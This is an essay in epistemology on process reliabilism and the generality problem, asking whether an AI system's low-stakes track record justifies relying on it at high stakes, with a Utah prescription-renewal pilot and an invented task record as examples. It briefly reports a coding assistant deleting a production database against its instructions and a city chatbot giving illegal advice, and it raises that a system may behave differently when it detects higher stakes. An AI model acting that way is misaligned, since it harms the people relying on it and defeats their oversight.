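# The generality problem for reliabilism and AI track records across stakes

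## Reliabilism, track records and stakes

Process reliabilism is the theory in epistemology that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably yields true beliefs. Philosophers developed it for sight, memory and inference, and some now apply it to reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The usual evidence that such a system is reliable is its track record, the checked outcomes of its past tasks. The stakes of a task are the size of the loss if the system errs or misbehaves, and they are low in most recorded tasks. How far such a record supports relying on the system when the stakes are high is partly a philosophical problem and partly a statistical one.

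Suppose a clinic has used an AI system for a year to renew eight thousand routine prescriptions. Doctors have checked the results, and the few mistakes they found hurt nobody. The clinic now cites this record as a reason to let the system decide whether a patient who takes a blood thinner should stop taking it before an operation. Wrongly stopping the drug can cause a stroke, and wrongly continuing it can cause a fatal bleed.

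Utah has a programme roughly like this. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* allows the health company Doctronic to use AI to renew prescriptions that a licensed provider has already written, but not to issue new ones or handle controlled drugs. According to Fortune (2026), a doctor must review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication before the AI may process that category alone. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a different rule, under which doctors review the first 250 patients as the requests come in and the next 1,000 afterwards. The two rules would provide very different amounts of evidence, because the programme covers 192 drugs and 250 patients spread evenly across them come to little more than one patient per drug.

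Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that, over the first five months, the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the system's recommendations to renew. The sample was small, the physicians were Doctronic's own, and doctors were still checking the system's work. Fortune reported that the founders hope to move on to new prescriptions in low-risk situations, such as antibiotics, if the system proves safe. A record of renewals would then be used to support a different kind of decision.

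### Goldman's theory

The standard statement of process reliabilism is the philosopher Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). Goldman began with ways of forming beliefs that nearly everyone regards as bad, such as wishful thinking, guesswork, confused reasoning and hasty generalization. He observed that these produce errors much of the time, whereas perception, memory, good reasoning and introspection mostly produce true beliefs. So he proposed that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that causes it, where reliability is roughly a tendency to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. On this view, justification comes in degrees. Someone who gets a good look at a mountain goat from thirty yards has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses it far off, because hurried looks at distant things mislead more often.

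Two of Goldman's refinements to reliabilism matter for AI. The first deals with processes that take beliefs as inputs. Sound reasoning from false premises will often give false conclusions, so Goldman requires such a process only to be *conditionally reliable*, meaning that enough of its outputs must be true when its inputs are true. The resulting belief is justified only if the input beliefs were justified too. If a nurse misreads a dose and the system reasons correctly from the figure she enters, the fault lies in the input. The second refinement deals with evidence against a reliable process. Goldman imagines a man, Jones, whose parents tell him, falsely but on excellent apparent authority, that almost all his memories of being seven are mistaken. Jones goes on trusting those memories. His memory is in fact reliable, but his beliefs seem unjustified because he ignored evidence he ought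 to have used. Goldman amended the theory to give that verdict. On the amended theory, a clinic with good evidence against its system would not be justified in believing the system's outputs, even if the system were in fact reliable.

A *process token* is a single event of forming a belief, such as a doctor accepting a particular answer from an AI system this morning. A *process type* is a kind that includes many tokens, such as accepting answers from that system. Only types have a reliability, because a single acceptance produces either a true belief or a false one, and a figure like 80% makes sense only for a collection. Every token belongs to many types at once, which gives rise to the generality problem for reliabilism.

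The definition doesn't require the believer to understand the process, or even to know that it is reliable. This makes process reliabilism a form of *externalism* about justification, which means that the facts that justify a belief may be ones the believer can't discover by reflection. *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor, 2026) explains that this broke sharply with a tradition going back to Descartes, in which the grounds of justification had to be accessible to the person's own mind. Goldman gives the example of someone who has forgotten the compelling evidence they once had for a belief. That person can't give a justification when asked, but on Goldman's view the belief is still justified.

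Many philosophers have thought this too generous. The best-known objection is Laurence BonJour's case of Norman, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) sets out. Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against his having it. When it leads him to believe that the President is in New York, his belief comes from a reliable process but hardly seems justified. Goldman later developed one reply, which turns the theory into an account of how people judge justification. People observe how well various processes have performed in the actual world, list them as approved or disapproved, and judge a belief by which list its process is on. Most people's disapproved list includes clairvoyance or something much like it.

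People who rely on an AI system are usually better placed than Norman, since they have some record of its past performance. But that record is distinct from the system's reliability. For a strict reliabilist, the system's reliability justifies the doctor's belief in its answer, whether or not anyone has kept a record. The record bears on a further belief, that the system is reliable, which is caused by a separate process of inference from past cases. Beddor makes the parallel point that a person's confidence in his senses may come partly from remembering that they have seldom been wrong, and that this confidence is justified if that way of reaching it is reliable. The clinic has to decide in advance whether to use the system and cannot observe its reliability directly, so in practice the decision depends on how good the inference from the record is.

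### Why the theory suits opaque systems

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) defines a system as *opaque* if neither its users nor its developers have a reliable method of seeing how particular inputs lead to particular outputs. Systems built on large neural networks tend to be opaque. If justification required understanding a system's reasoning, hardly anyone would be justified in believing an opaque system's outputs.

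Reliabilism offers a way round this. According to Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, it is attractive because it replaces inspecting a model's reasoning with something measurable. If a person believes whatever the model outputs, the chance that a given belief is true equals the model's accuracy over the relevant set of situations. Some philosophers have built an account of trust in computers on this basis, called computational reliabilism, which *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) presents as an extension of Goldman's theory. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) likewise grounds rational trust partly in demonstrated reliability, and counts a poor track record as a good reason to withhold trust. On such accounts, belief is licensed by "the empirical record of the model's tracking against the phenomenon", as *Reliability, Faithfulness,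 and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) puts it. But the same paper requires the model to predict accurately across the population on which the surrounding practice has validated it.

Vandenburgh gives an example of that condition failing. A hospital trains a model to detect Covid-19 in chest x-rays, taking the negative images from one public collection and the positive images from another. The model does extremely well in testing, partly because it uses differences between the collections that have nothing to do with the disease, such as the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. It does less well on images from elsewhere. Vandenburgh concludes that reliability is too weak a basis for trust, and that users need to be in a position to *know* that the outputs are correct. A reliabilist could reply that the hospital measured reliability over the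 wrong images, and that testing the model on its own patients would have exposed the problem. That is a fair answer, but it concedes that whether the model counts as reliable depends mostly on what we include in "the relevant set of situations".

### Believing an output and letting a system act

Vandenburgh considers users ranging from those who treat an algorithm's output as one factor among several to those who leave the decision entirely to the algorithm. Somewhere along this range, the main worry changes from a false output, such as a wrong answer that a doctor believes, to a harmful act, such as the system itself wrongly cancelling a prescription. A false output does damage only if somebody believes it, and that person may still catch the mistake.

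Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite a New York City government chatbot that gave illegal business advice and a Replit coding assistant that deleted a production database although its instructions forbade this. The deletion was an action, not a false statement, and an assistant could do such a thing while completing its task successfully. An agent (an AI system that uses tools to take actions) can also fail a task without causing harm. So the number of tasks an agent completes does not show how many it carried out harmlessly.

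For acts there is also the question of how bad each failure is. Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's safety as

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation) × (average severity of a violation),

where a violation is a breach of some fixed constraint, such as a ban on destructive operations, and severity is 0.25 for a minor breach, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. An agent that commits a minor breach in 4% of its tasks scores 0.99. So does an agent that commits a serious breach in 1% of them. The two are hardly equally fit to be left alone with a database. The paper keeps safety out of its overall reliability score for a related reason, that averaging it with other qualities would hide rare catastrophes.

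Goldman's theory is about beliefs, but it also applies indirectly to letting a system act. Beddor explains reliability in general as a regular tendency to produce successful outputs, as when a vending machine delivers the item one selected. A system can be reliable in this sense whether it produces statements or actions, once someone has settled what counts as success. Anyone who hands a task to a system also believes that it will do the task without serious harm, and normally infers this from how it has behaved before. Goldman addresses such inferences when he says that a belief about a population is less justified if it rests on instances from "a narrow sector of the population", because inferences from such samples go wrong more often. His point applies to a record of eight thousand prescription renewals, which is a large sample but comes from a narrow sector.

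### The reliability demanded and the reliability measured

Written out in full, the clinic's argument goes something like this:

1. On its past tasks, nearly all of them minor, the system failed at a rate *f*.
2. On decisions about blood thinners it would fail at about the same rate.
3. A failure rate of about *f* is low enough for decisions about blood thinners.
4. Therefore the clinic is justified in relying on the system for those decisions.

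High stakes make trouble for both premise 2 and premise 3, and discussions of AI and risk often slide from one to the other.

Premise 3 concerns how much reliability the clinic should demand. If a mistake about a blood thinner does a thousand times as much harm as a mistake about a renewal, a clinic that wants the same expected harm per decision needs a failure rate a thousand times lower, say one in a million instead of one in a thousand. Engineers routinely reason this way. Rabanser and colleagues mention, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Philosophers disagree about whether higher stakes raise the standard for justified belief itself or only the standard for acting on a belief. Goldman's original theory is of little help here, since he thought that our ordinary concept of justification sets no precise threshold.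 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says only that the required proportion of truths must be above one half, and presumably well above.

Premise 2 is about the reliability that the record measures, and no choice of threshold can make it true. Suppose the clinic would accept one mistake in a hundred decisions about blood thinners. The system's record on renewals, one mistake in a thousand, is well within that threshold. But if the system would get one blood-thinner decision in ten wrong, it is too unreliable even for this lenient threshold, and the clinic missed that because it compared the threshold with the error rate for renewals. A longer record of the same kind may not help either. If 2% of tasks are grave, a system that fails all of them and no others still succeeds 98% of the time.

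Goldman calls the threshold for reliability vague, then turns to what a "tendency" to produce truths amounts to. He remarks that people mostly just assume that the observed frequency of truth and error will hold approximately in the long run and in realistic situations that never arise. Beddor also separates the question of how reliable a process must be from the question of which situations it should be assessed over. Applied to stakes, the assumption Goldman describes is that a record built up at low stakes measures the reliability needed at high ones. This is usually harmless for eyesight, since people use their eyes in much the same way on important and unimportant occasions. It needs an argument for an AI system, because grave tasks may be harder or rarer than minor ones, and the system may behave differently when it detects that more is at stake.

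### Why the question is live in 2026

Agents now carry out long tasks that people cannot check in full. In November, the evaluation group METR published an assessment by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR's tests now include tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) calls it an open question how far progress on automatically checkable tasks carries over to work where success is harder to measure. Agents may also work in settings such as critical infrastructure and financial services, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that the potential harm from a wrong action grows with an agent's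 access and with the stakes.

AI track records come mostly from low-stakes work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions that customers' agents took using the company's Claude models. Almost half were in software engineering, the vast majority were low-risk, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and the data cover one company's traffic up to early 2026, so the exact figures deserve some caution. People were also less involved in harder work. They had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, partly, Anthropic suggests, because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. New users of Anthropic's coding agent let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so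 in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users, so they were still monitoring its work.

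## The generality problem and the choice of a reference class

Anyone who argues from a track record has to decide which of the recorded tasks to count. For process reliabilism, this is an instance of the generality problem. Goldman recognised the problem in his original paper. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, developed it into a full objection and concluded that reliabilism looks hopeless.

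### Conee and Feldman's argument

Their example is a woman called Smith, who has good eyesight and knows the common trees. She looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple, and comes to believe that there is a maple near the house. Her belief is plainly justified, and a reliabilist will want to explain this by the reliability of the process that produced it. The argument against the reliabilist runs roughly as follows:

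1. According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it.
2. What produced Smith's belief was a sequence of particular events in her eyes and brain, which happened only once.
3. Only types of process have a reliability.
4. Smith's sequence belongs to an unlimited number of types, and these differ widely in reliability.
5. So nothing follows from reliabilism about Smith's belief until reliabilists specify the type whose reliability counts.
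6. Nobody has found an acceptable way to specify it, whether from common sense, from science or from the context in which people discuss the belief.
7. So reliabilism looks hopeless.

The maple tree example illustrates premise 4. Smith forms a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. She also judges that a maple is near because she sees leaves with a distinctive maple shape, which is more reliable. But she is also identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, in this case a window, and people are generally bad at that because they can't see through most solid obstructions. All three descriptions are true of her. The last one seems perverse, but a reliabilist needs a reason to set it aside other than that it gives the wrong answer about Smith.

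Most reliabilists accept the argument through step 5, so its success depends mostly on premise 6. Conee and Feldman support that premise by finding fault with each proposal that existed in 1998. These failures are evidence that the next attempt will fail too, but they don't prove it, and Conee and Feldman allow that a "brand new idea" might change matters. Olsson (2011), in *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, adds that much of the dispute is empirical, since it depends on how often people agree about reliability. If they nearly always agree, then they presumably narrow the types down somehow, even if nobody can state the rule. That would be more reassuring about eyesight, which people have judged all their lives, than about AI systems, which they have used for a few years.

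Conee and Feldman set three conditions on a solution. One is that it must be principled, meaning that a general rule has to pick the type. Saying that a horse wins races because it is "the suitable type of horse" explains nothing if suitability is decided by looking at the winners. A company would make the same mistake if it advertised its AI system as reliable on suitable tasks and reclassified a task as unsuitable whenever the system failed at it. The rule may be vague or depend on context, but it has to give an answer wherever there is a definite fact about whether a belief is justified.

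A solution must also give defensible verdicts. Many rules assign each token exactly one type, but most of them would make careful beliefs unjustified or careless ones justified. Finally, a solution must be faithful to reliabilism. Suppose a philosopher recognises only two types, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence". Her verdicts might be excellent, but they would depend entirely on which evidence counts as adequate, so her theory is really evidentialism, the view that justification depends on the believer's evidence. A proposal to measure an AI system only on tasks where it is reasonable to trust it has the same flaw, because it relies on the notion of reasonable trust that it was supposed to explain.

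### Types that are too narrow or too broad

Feldman named two ways of choosing a type badly in 1985, and Kampa defines both in *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*. The *single-case problem* arises when a type is so specific that only one token belongs to it. Kampa's example is the type "inferring that one is writing this essay on January 1 at noon". Its one instance produced a true belief, so the type is 100% reliable and the belief counts as perfectly justified. Had the belief been false, the type would have been 0% reliable, however carefully the person had reasoned. With a type this specific, whether a belief is justified depends only on whether it is true.

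The *no-distinction problem* arises when a type is so general that it includes both well-formed and badly formed beliefs. If the type is "inferring", then a careful inference and a hasty generalization are equally justified. Conee and Feldman make the same complaint about "brief and hasty scanning", one of Goldman's own categories. Someone can tell at a glance that there is a tree in the yard, but not how many leaves it has.

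Between the extremes, the verdict can change each time the type is narrowed. In an example from a summary on the philosophy index PhilPapers, the belief that one is looking at a computer is moderately justified if the type is visual perception, highly justified if it is visual perception under favourable conditions, and impeccably justified if it is visual perception under favourable conditions at this very place and time.

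A type can be too narrow even when it has many instances. Goldman once suggested grouping together only processes that share all the same causal features, from the initial experience to the final belief. Conee and Feldman respond with the example of an elm leaf that has a particular number of tiny notches around its edge, a look that only elms have. Smith recognises the leaf because she knows elms. Jones believes that nine is the magic number for elms, so he counts the notches, divides by six, gets nine, and concludes that the tree is an elm. Since only elms ever look like that, both of these very specific processes are perfectly reliable, and the flaw in Jones's method shows up only when it is tested on other leaves. The same problem arises for Vandenburgh's chest x-ray model. It might diagnose one particular image correctly because of the empty space above the patient's shoulders, and a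 type restricted to images exactly like that one would conceal the fault.

### One record, several reliabilities

Suppose an AI system has done 10,000 tasks, and people have checked every one. They sorted the tasks by stakes before looking at the results, and the next task is high-stakes.

| Class of tasks | Tasks | Failures | Observed success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 10,000 | 67 | 99.33% |
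| Low stakes | 9,600 | 48 | 99.5% |
| Medium stakes | 380 | 19 | 95% |
| Medium or high stakes | 400 | 19 | 95.25% |
| High stakes | 20 | 0 | 100% |

The next task belongs to three of these classes: all tasks, medium-or-high-stakes tasks and high-stakes tasks. The class of all tasks has the no-distinction problem because it gives every task the same 99.33% success rate, although the system failed ten times as often at medium stakes as at low stakes. High-stakes results also barely affect this rate. If the system had failed all 20 of its high-stakes tasks, the rate would have dropped only to 99.13%.

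The high-stakes class resembles the next task most closely, but its perfect record of 20 successes is weak evidence. The failure rate could be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. A system that failed 5% of its high-stakes tasks would still succeed at 20 in a row more than a third of the time. Narrowing the class further, say to high-stakes tasks with exactly the next task's features, soon leaves no past cases.

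Strictly, the generality problem doesn't arise for the 99.5% figure, because the problem concerns which of a token's own types to use, and the next task isn't a low-stakes task. Anyone who quotes 99.5% as the system's reliability on the next task is making a transfer, using a record from one class to estimate reliability in another. The 99.33% figure rests on nearly the same evidence, since 96% of all tasks are low-stakes. Quoting it looks more respectable because the next task does belong to the class of all tasks, and this broader description makes the transfer look like an ordinary statistic about the system.

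How much the choice of reference class matters depends on how much reliability the user needs. If 80% is enough, the choice hardly matters, because even a 14% failure rate would meet that standard. If the user needs 99%, the system passes when judged on all tasks but falls well short on medium-or-high-stakes tasks. On high-stakes tasks alone, nobody can tell whether it meets that standard. A user can therefore sometimes avoid the problem by checking that every plausible class gives the same answer. But the answers are most likely to differ when the required reliability is high, and users tend to require high reliability when the stakes are high.

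### The reference class problem in probability

Philosophers of probability faced a similar difficulty long before reliabilism. In *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866, John Venn supposed that nine out of ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira, while nine out of ten people with consumption benefit from it. John Smith is an Englishman with consumption. Both statistics could be correct, yet they support opposite conclusions about whether he should go. This is the *reference class problem*: the probability we assign to a single case depends on the class we put it in, and the case belongs to many classes.

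Hans Reichenbach, who identified probabilities with long-run frequencies, recommended using the narrowest class for which one can compile reliable statistics. This is sensible advice, and insurers do something similar, but it gives an odd result for the invented record. Twenty high-stakes tasks are too few for reliable statistics, so a user following the rule would use the class of 400 medium-or-high-stakes tasks, where the success rate is 95.25%. But 380 of those 400 are medium-stakes tasks, so the larger class has better statistics only because it includes so many tasks unlike the next one, which is high-stakes.

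Reichenbach's advice also shows how the two problems differ. The reliability of a process type does not depend on how often anyone has observed it. If "relying on this system for high-stakes tasks" is the relevant type, a reliabilist has no reason to prefer a broader one merely because the record contains only 20 instances. Someone estimating a probability from data does have to consider the number of instances, because a narrower class resembles the case in question more closely but contains fewer instances.

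The problems also differ in what may define a class. Any feature can define a reference class, including a patient's nationality or the day of the week, but a process type is supposed to capture something about how the belief came about. A high-stakes task belongs to the reference class of high-stakes tasks, but it involves a different type of process only if the system does something different when more is at stake.

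Alan Hájek's *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) separates a metaphysical version of the problem from an epistemological one. The metaphysical problem is what *the* probability of an event is when each reference class yields a different number. Hájek answers that probabilities are always conditional on something. The probability that John Smith will benefit given that he is English doesn't conflict with the probability that he will benefit given that he has consumption, because they are different quantities. But Smith still has to decide whether to sail, and Hájek concedes that the epistemological problem of which probability should guide him remains.

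Reliabilists can't easily use the metaphysical half of this solution. They could hold that Smith's belief about the maple is justified relative to one type and unjustified relative to another, but people who ask whether her belief is justified expect a single answer, and Conee and Feldman assume in their example that there is one. The epistemological half applies directly to AI. A clinic could accept every row of the table as a true conditional statement about its system and still not know which row it should use for the next decision.

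### Whether every theory has the problem

In epistemology, Bishop (2009) has a title similar to Hájek's, *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem*. He argues that evidentialists and other opponents of reliabilism face the problem too. He thinks any plausible theory must allow that people sometimes justify a belief by their knowledge that they reached it reliably. He calls this *reflective justification*, and his main example is a doctor who relies on an algorithm.

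Sandra has to judge whether Sam, who has had a heart attack, is at high risk of dying within 30 days. She uses a simple decision tree. If Sam's lowest systolic blood pressure in the first 24 hours was 91 or lower, he is at high risk. If it was higher, he is at low risk unless he is over 62 and has sinus tachycardia, a rapid heartbeat. Sandra knows that this tree classifies patients more reliably than doctors do, and when it classifies Sam as low risk, she believes it. Her belief seems justified because she knows that the tree is reliable.

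Bishop compares her with Paula, who balances her checkbook from noon to 4:55. Paula does several thousand simple sums, almost all correctly, and then spends five minutes forming absurdly optimistic beliefs about her future. She defends these beliefs by saying they came from a highly reliable type of process, the type that produced her beliefs between noon and five. By that measure, her optimism has a better record than Sandra's belief about the tree. Everyone agrees that Paula's optimistic beliefs are unjustified, but anyone who accepts Sandra's defence and rejects Paula's needs a reason why one type counts and the other doesn't. Bishop argues that no theory can supply that reason if the generality problem has no solution.

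Bishop considers several ways to avoid the problem. One is to say that the relevant type is whichever one the person has decided to follow, but Paula could have decided on hers in advance. Another is to say that Sandra is reasoning inductively, from the fact that most of the tree's classifications are right to the conclusion that this one probably is, but Paula can reason in the same way about her afternoon. A third is to say that Sandra is justified by her evidence about Sam's age and blood pressure, and that the tree's reliability plays no part. He answers this with a case in which someone who knows almost nothing about American presidents learns from a historian of proven reliability that Lincoln was the sixteenth. This person has no other evidence about Lincoln.

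An opponent might insist that some basic principle of rationality picks out Sandra's tree and excludes Paula's afternoon. Bishop replies that once someone states this principle, reliabilists can use it too. He imagines another doctor, Andres, whose mind naturally follows the same decision tree without his knowing it. Whatever makes the tree the relevant type for Sandra should also make it the relevant type for Andres, and his is the kind of case reliabilists need to handle.

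Not all critics have accepted this. Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, argues that an evidentialist can explain Bishop's examples without facing a similar problem, and *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?* also argues that evidentialism has no parallel problem. Tolly (2017), in *A defense of parrying responses to the generality problem*, sides with Bishop and argues that his kind of reply is much stronger than critics have appreciated.

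Bishop's argument seems weakest where it treats Sandra's and Paula's inductions as exactly alike. Paula is ignoring her own knowledge that her last few beliefs came from hope rather than arithmetic, and that hope is a poor guide to the future. An inference from a class to one of its members is good only if one has no reason to think that the member differs from the rest in a way that matters. An evidentialist can therefore criticize Paula without a rule that assigns a single relevant type to every belief.

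But every case differs from the others in some respect, so somebody has to judge which cases differ "in a way that matters." This is easy with Paula, because everyone already knows about wishful thinking, but much harder with the invented record. The failure rate rose tenfold between low and medium stakes, which is some reason to think that stakes, or something associated with them, matter. The 20 high-stakes tasks without a failure are a weaker reason to think they don't. So Bishop may be wrong that every *theory* of justification needs a solution to the generality problem, but he is much more convincing that people need one when they cite a known success rate as their reason for relying on something, as users of AI systems often do.

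### What makes a belief justified and what an evaluator should measure

Reliabilists can answer the demand for a rule by appealing to externalism. On their view, a belief can be justified even if nobody can state the rule, so long as there is a fact about which type is relevant and that type is reliable. The reliabilist has to assume that such a fact exists, but doesn't have to know what it is. Newman (2009) sets out this reply in *The No-Miracles Argument, reliabilism, and a methodological version of the generality problem*, while discussing philosophers who use reliabilism to defend scientific realism, the view that successful scientific theories are approximately true.

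This is a decent defence of ordinary beliefs, since Smith can know that there is a maple outside without settling a dispute in epistemology. It might also work for a doctor who has already accepted an AI system's answer.

The reply doesn't help a clinic that is still deciding whether to rely on the system. The clinic wants to know whether the relevant type is reliable, not that its doctors' beliefs will be justified if it is. To find out, someone has to choose a set of past cases and count the failures, which requires specifying the type. Externalists have to do this too, because their theory is about what makes a belief justified, not what an evaluator should measure.

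The problem also arises for the clinic's own inference from the record to the system's reliability, since that inference is also a process of many types. It is an instance of both "extrapolating from 10,000 checked tasks", which is probably quite a reliable way to form beliefs, and "extrapolating from minor tasks to grave ones", which may be much less reliable.

Newman finds a similar problem in the methods of science. His example is inference to the best explanation, the practice of accepting whichever theory would best explain the evidence. He argues that scientists have judged explanations by very different standards, such as whether they describe a causal mechanism, unify separate phenomena or are simple, and that none of these standards has been uniformly reliable. Unification favoured Newton's mechanics, but it also favoured the false theory that heat is a fluid called caloric. Scientists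 who accepted Newton's theory could have been making an inference based on any of these standards, and Newman sees no rule for deciding which.

He regards this as a metaphysical problem about whether "inference to the best explanation" names a single type of inference. His historical cases don't quite establish that it doesn't, since they are also compatible with scientists having had several good reasons at once. But someone evaluating an AI system needs only the weaker claim that one name can cover methods of very different reliability, as "arguing from past performance" does.

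An evaluator can report the success rate for several reference classes and show how much the decision depends on the choice, whereas a theorist of justification has to find the one correct class. The evaluator can also add to the record. If doctors supervised 300 more high-stakes tasks and found no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would fall from about 14% to about 1%.

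## Rules for picking the process type, applied to an AI system

Since the 1990s, philosophers have proposed several rules for picking the one process type whose reliability decides whether a belief is justified. Two cases from the clinic are enough to compare these rules. On Monday a doctor accepts the system's answer that a patient should stay on the same blood-pressure tablets. On Tuesday she accepts its answer that another patient should stop taking a blood thinner before an operation. If both acceptances belong to one type, the thousands of past renewals are instances of the process she used on Tuesday. Otherwise, they are instances of a different process, and the clinic needs an argument that reliability on renewals carries over to stopping a blood thinner.

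### The evaluator's context

Mark Heller (1995) holds that there is no fixed rule and that asking reliabilists for one is unreasonable. *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* (Dutant and Olsson 2013) interprets him as saying that the correct level of generality varies with the context in which people discuss the belief. So whether Monday and Tuesday count as the same type depends on who is discussing them. For an administrator reviewing the year's results, the type might be relying on the system. For a surgeon worried about bleeding, it might be relying on the system for blood thinners.

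Conee and Feldman allow that context sometimes narrows the types in this way. In a passage quoted in *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem* (Olsson 2016), they imagine Jones, who can start his old car by rolling it downhill, by jump-starting it, or by praying and turning the key. Praying seldom works. If Jones lists these methods, jump-starts the car, and then says that the process he just used is reliable, his meaning is clear. But people who ask whether a belief is justified have rarely made such a list, and Conee and Feldman think that nothing else in a typical conversation narrows the types as the list does.

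This objection is weaker for AI than for eyesight because evaluators of AI often do draw up lists. Utah's rule, according to Fortune, counts renewals separately for each category of medication. Hájek's answer leaves a bigger problem, which is that the administrator and the surgeon can both be right and the clinic still has to decide about Tuesday's patient. If it adopts the surgeon's context, it needs evidence about blood thinners, and its record contains none.

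### The believer's evidence

Juan Comesaña (2006) picks the process type by the evidence the belief is based on. On his rule, a belief that *p* is justified if and only if the believer has some evidence *E*, bases the belief on *E*, and the type *producing a belief that p based on evidence E* is reliable.

If *p* stands for one particular claim rather than any claim, Tuesday's type includes only beliefs that this patient should stop this drug, and excludes the renewals. But types like that too easily count as reliable. Baker-Hytch (2018), in *Complexly Based Beliefs and the Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, describes Susan, who believes that Shakespeare was Francis Bacon because a friend who loves conspiracy theories said so. If the claim happened to be true, nobody who trusted the friend on that exact claim would have a false belief. Baker-Hytch uses the case against a different theory,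 on which what matters is whether the believer could easily have been wrong, but the same problem arises here.

If *p* can be any claim, the type is believing whatever the system outputs because the system outputs it. The Monday and Tuesday beliefs then share a type unless the doctor's evidence differs. Suppose the system is right about 99% of renewals and 90% of blood-thinner questions. A doctor who notices that Tuesday's question is about a blood thinner and takes this into account bases her belief on more evidence, and her type may be only 90% reliable. A colleague who accepts the output without noticing the drug uses the broader type, which is close to 99% reliable because most questions are renewals. The careless colleague's belief would then be better justified than hers. A reliabilist could respond as Goldman did to the case of Jones's childhood memories, by saying that the colleague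 ignored evidence he ought to have used.

Another objection is that the rule may not be faithful to reliabilism in Conee and Feldman's sense, because it relies on the notion of evidence. Comesaña answers that every theory of justification needs some account of what a belief is based on, so reliabilists are no worse off than anyone else. That seems fair. In *Algorithm and Parameters*, Lyons makes the more damaging point that Comesaña's rule ignores how a believer gets from the evidence to the belief. With an AI system, this may be what changes when more is at stake.

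### The way people ordinarily classify

Martin Jönsson (2013) makes justification relative to whoever is judging the belief. The relevant type is the one that person uses, or is disposed to use, in thinking about the process, and the degree of justification depends on how reliable the person estimates that type to be. The proposal is interesting only if people mostly agree about types.

Olsson suggested testing this by showing two groups film clips of people forming beliefs, such as Wilma looking at a tree in broad daylight. One group would judge whether each belief was justified, and the other whether the person had formed it reliably. Jönsson ran similar experiments. His subjects agreed on the process types to a significant degree, and unanimously in some examples, and their judgements of reliability correlated strongly with their judgements of justification.

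Olsson explains the agreement with a theory of how people classify objects, developed by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues. People shown a kitchen chair tend to call it a chair. "Furniture" would convey almost nothing about it, and "kitchen chair" adds little to "chair". In the same way, people say that Wilma saw the tree, not that she perceived it or saw it clearly. They would presumably say that the doctor went by what the AI told her on both Monday and Tuesday, which puts her two beliefs in one type.

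Goldman raised the difficulty that the same case can count as reliable or unreliable depending on how finely it is categorized. Suppose John sees Susan across a room, with something hiding her body but not her face. Seeing is reliable, seeing past an obstruction is unreliable, and seeing past an obstruction someone whose face is in plain view is reliable. Olsson amended his rule to handle such cases. One starts from the most specific category that people have in mind and notes whether they associate it with reliability or unreliability. The relevant type is the broadest category that includes the case and has the same association. The type is therefore seeing if the obstruction hides only Susan's body, and occluded seeing if it hides her face.

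Under the amended rule, the clinic would have to know whether people think the AI is reliable on blood thinners before it could tell whether the renewals belong to the same type as Tuesday's case. Suppose people regard going by the AI as reliable in general, and their most specific category for Tuesday's case is going by the AI on blood thinners. If they think that is reliable too, the type widens to going by the AI, which includes all the renewals. If they think it is unreliable, the type stays limited to blood thinners. The reasoning is circular if people base their opinion about blood thinners on the renewals.

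Lyons has two objections of his own. The first is that the rule doesn't limit how specific a category can be. The most specific category might contain only Tuesday's belief, and then the belief would be justified if and only if it was true. Olsson thinks people could in principle keep subdividing but in practice soon stop. Lyons's second objection is that the theory explains why people *call* beliefs justified, which may have little to do with whether they are. Olsson concedes part of this, since he calls his account descriptive and grants that it doesn't provide a method for finding the correct type when people disagree, as a vendor and a surgeon may well do.

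### Dividing a type wherever the success rate changes

James Beebe (2004) proposed a rule that refers to success rates directly. A type is a candidate only if all its members solve the same kind of information-processing problem, use the same algorithm, and share the same cognitive architecture, meaning the same set of basic cognitive capacities. Many types usually pass this test, so Beebe adds a statistical condition. A factor *F* is statistically relevant to a type *T* if

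P(true belief | *T* and *F*) ≠ P(true belief | *T*).

The relevant type is the broadest candidate within which no further factor is statistically relevant to reliability. Vision is more reliable in good light, so vision in good light and vision in poor light are separate types. Vision on Wednesdays is not a separate type, because the day doesn't affect reliability.

Under Beebe's rule, stakes are statistically relevant if the system errs more often on grave questions than on minor ones, and Monday and Tuesday then belong to different types. But if grave questions are only harder on average, difficulty may screen off stakes, meaning that stakes make no further difference among equally hard questions. An easy question about a blood thinner would then belong with the easy renewals. A factor matters if it changes the probability of error, even if nobody has noticed, so a clinic with few grave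 cases may be unable to tell which type it is dealing with.

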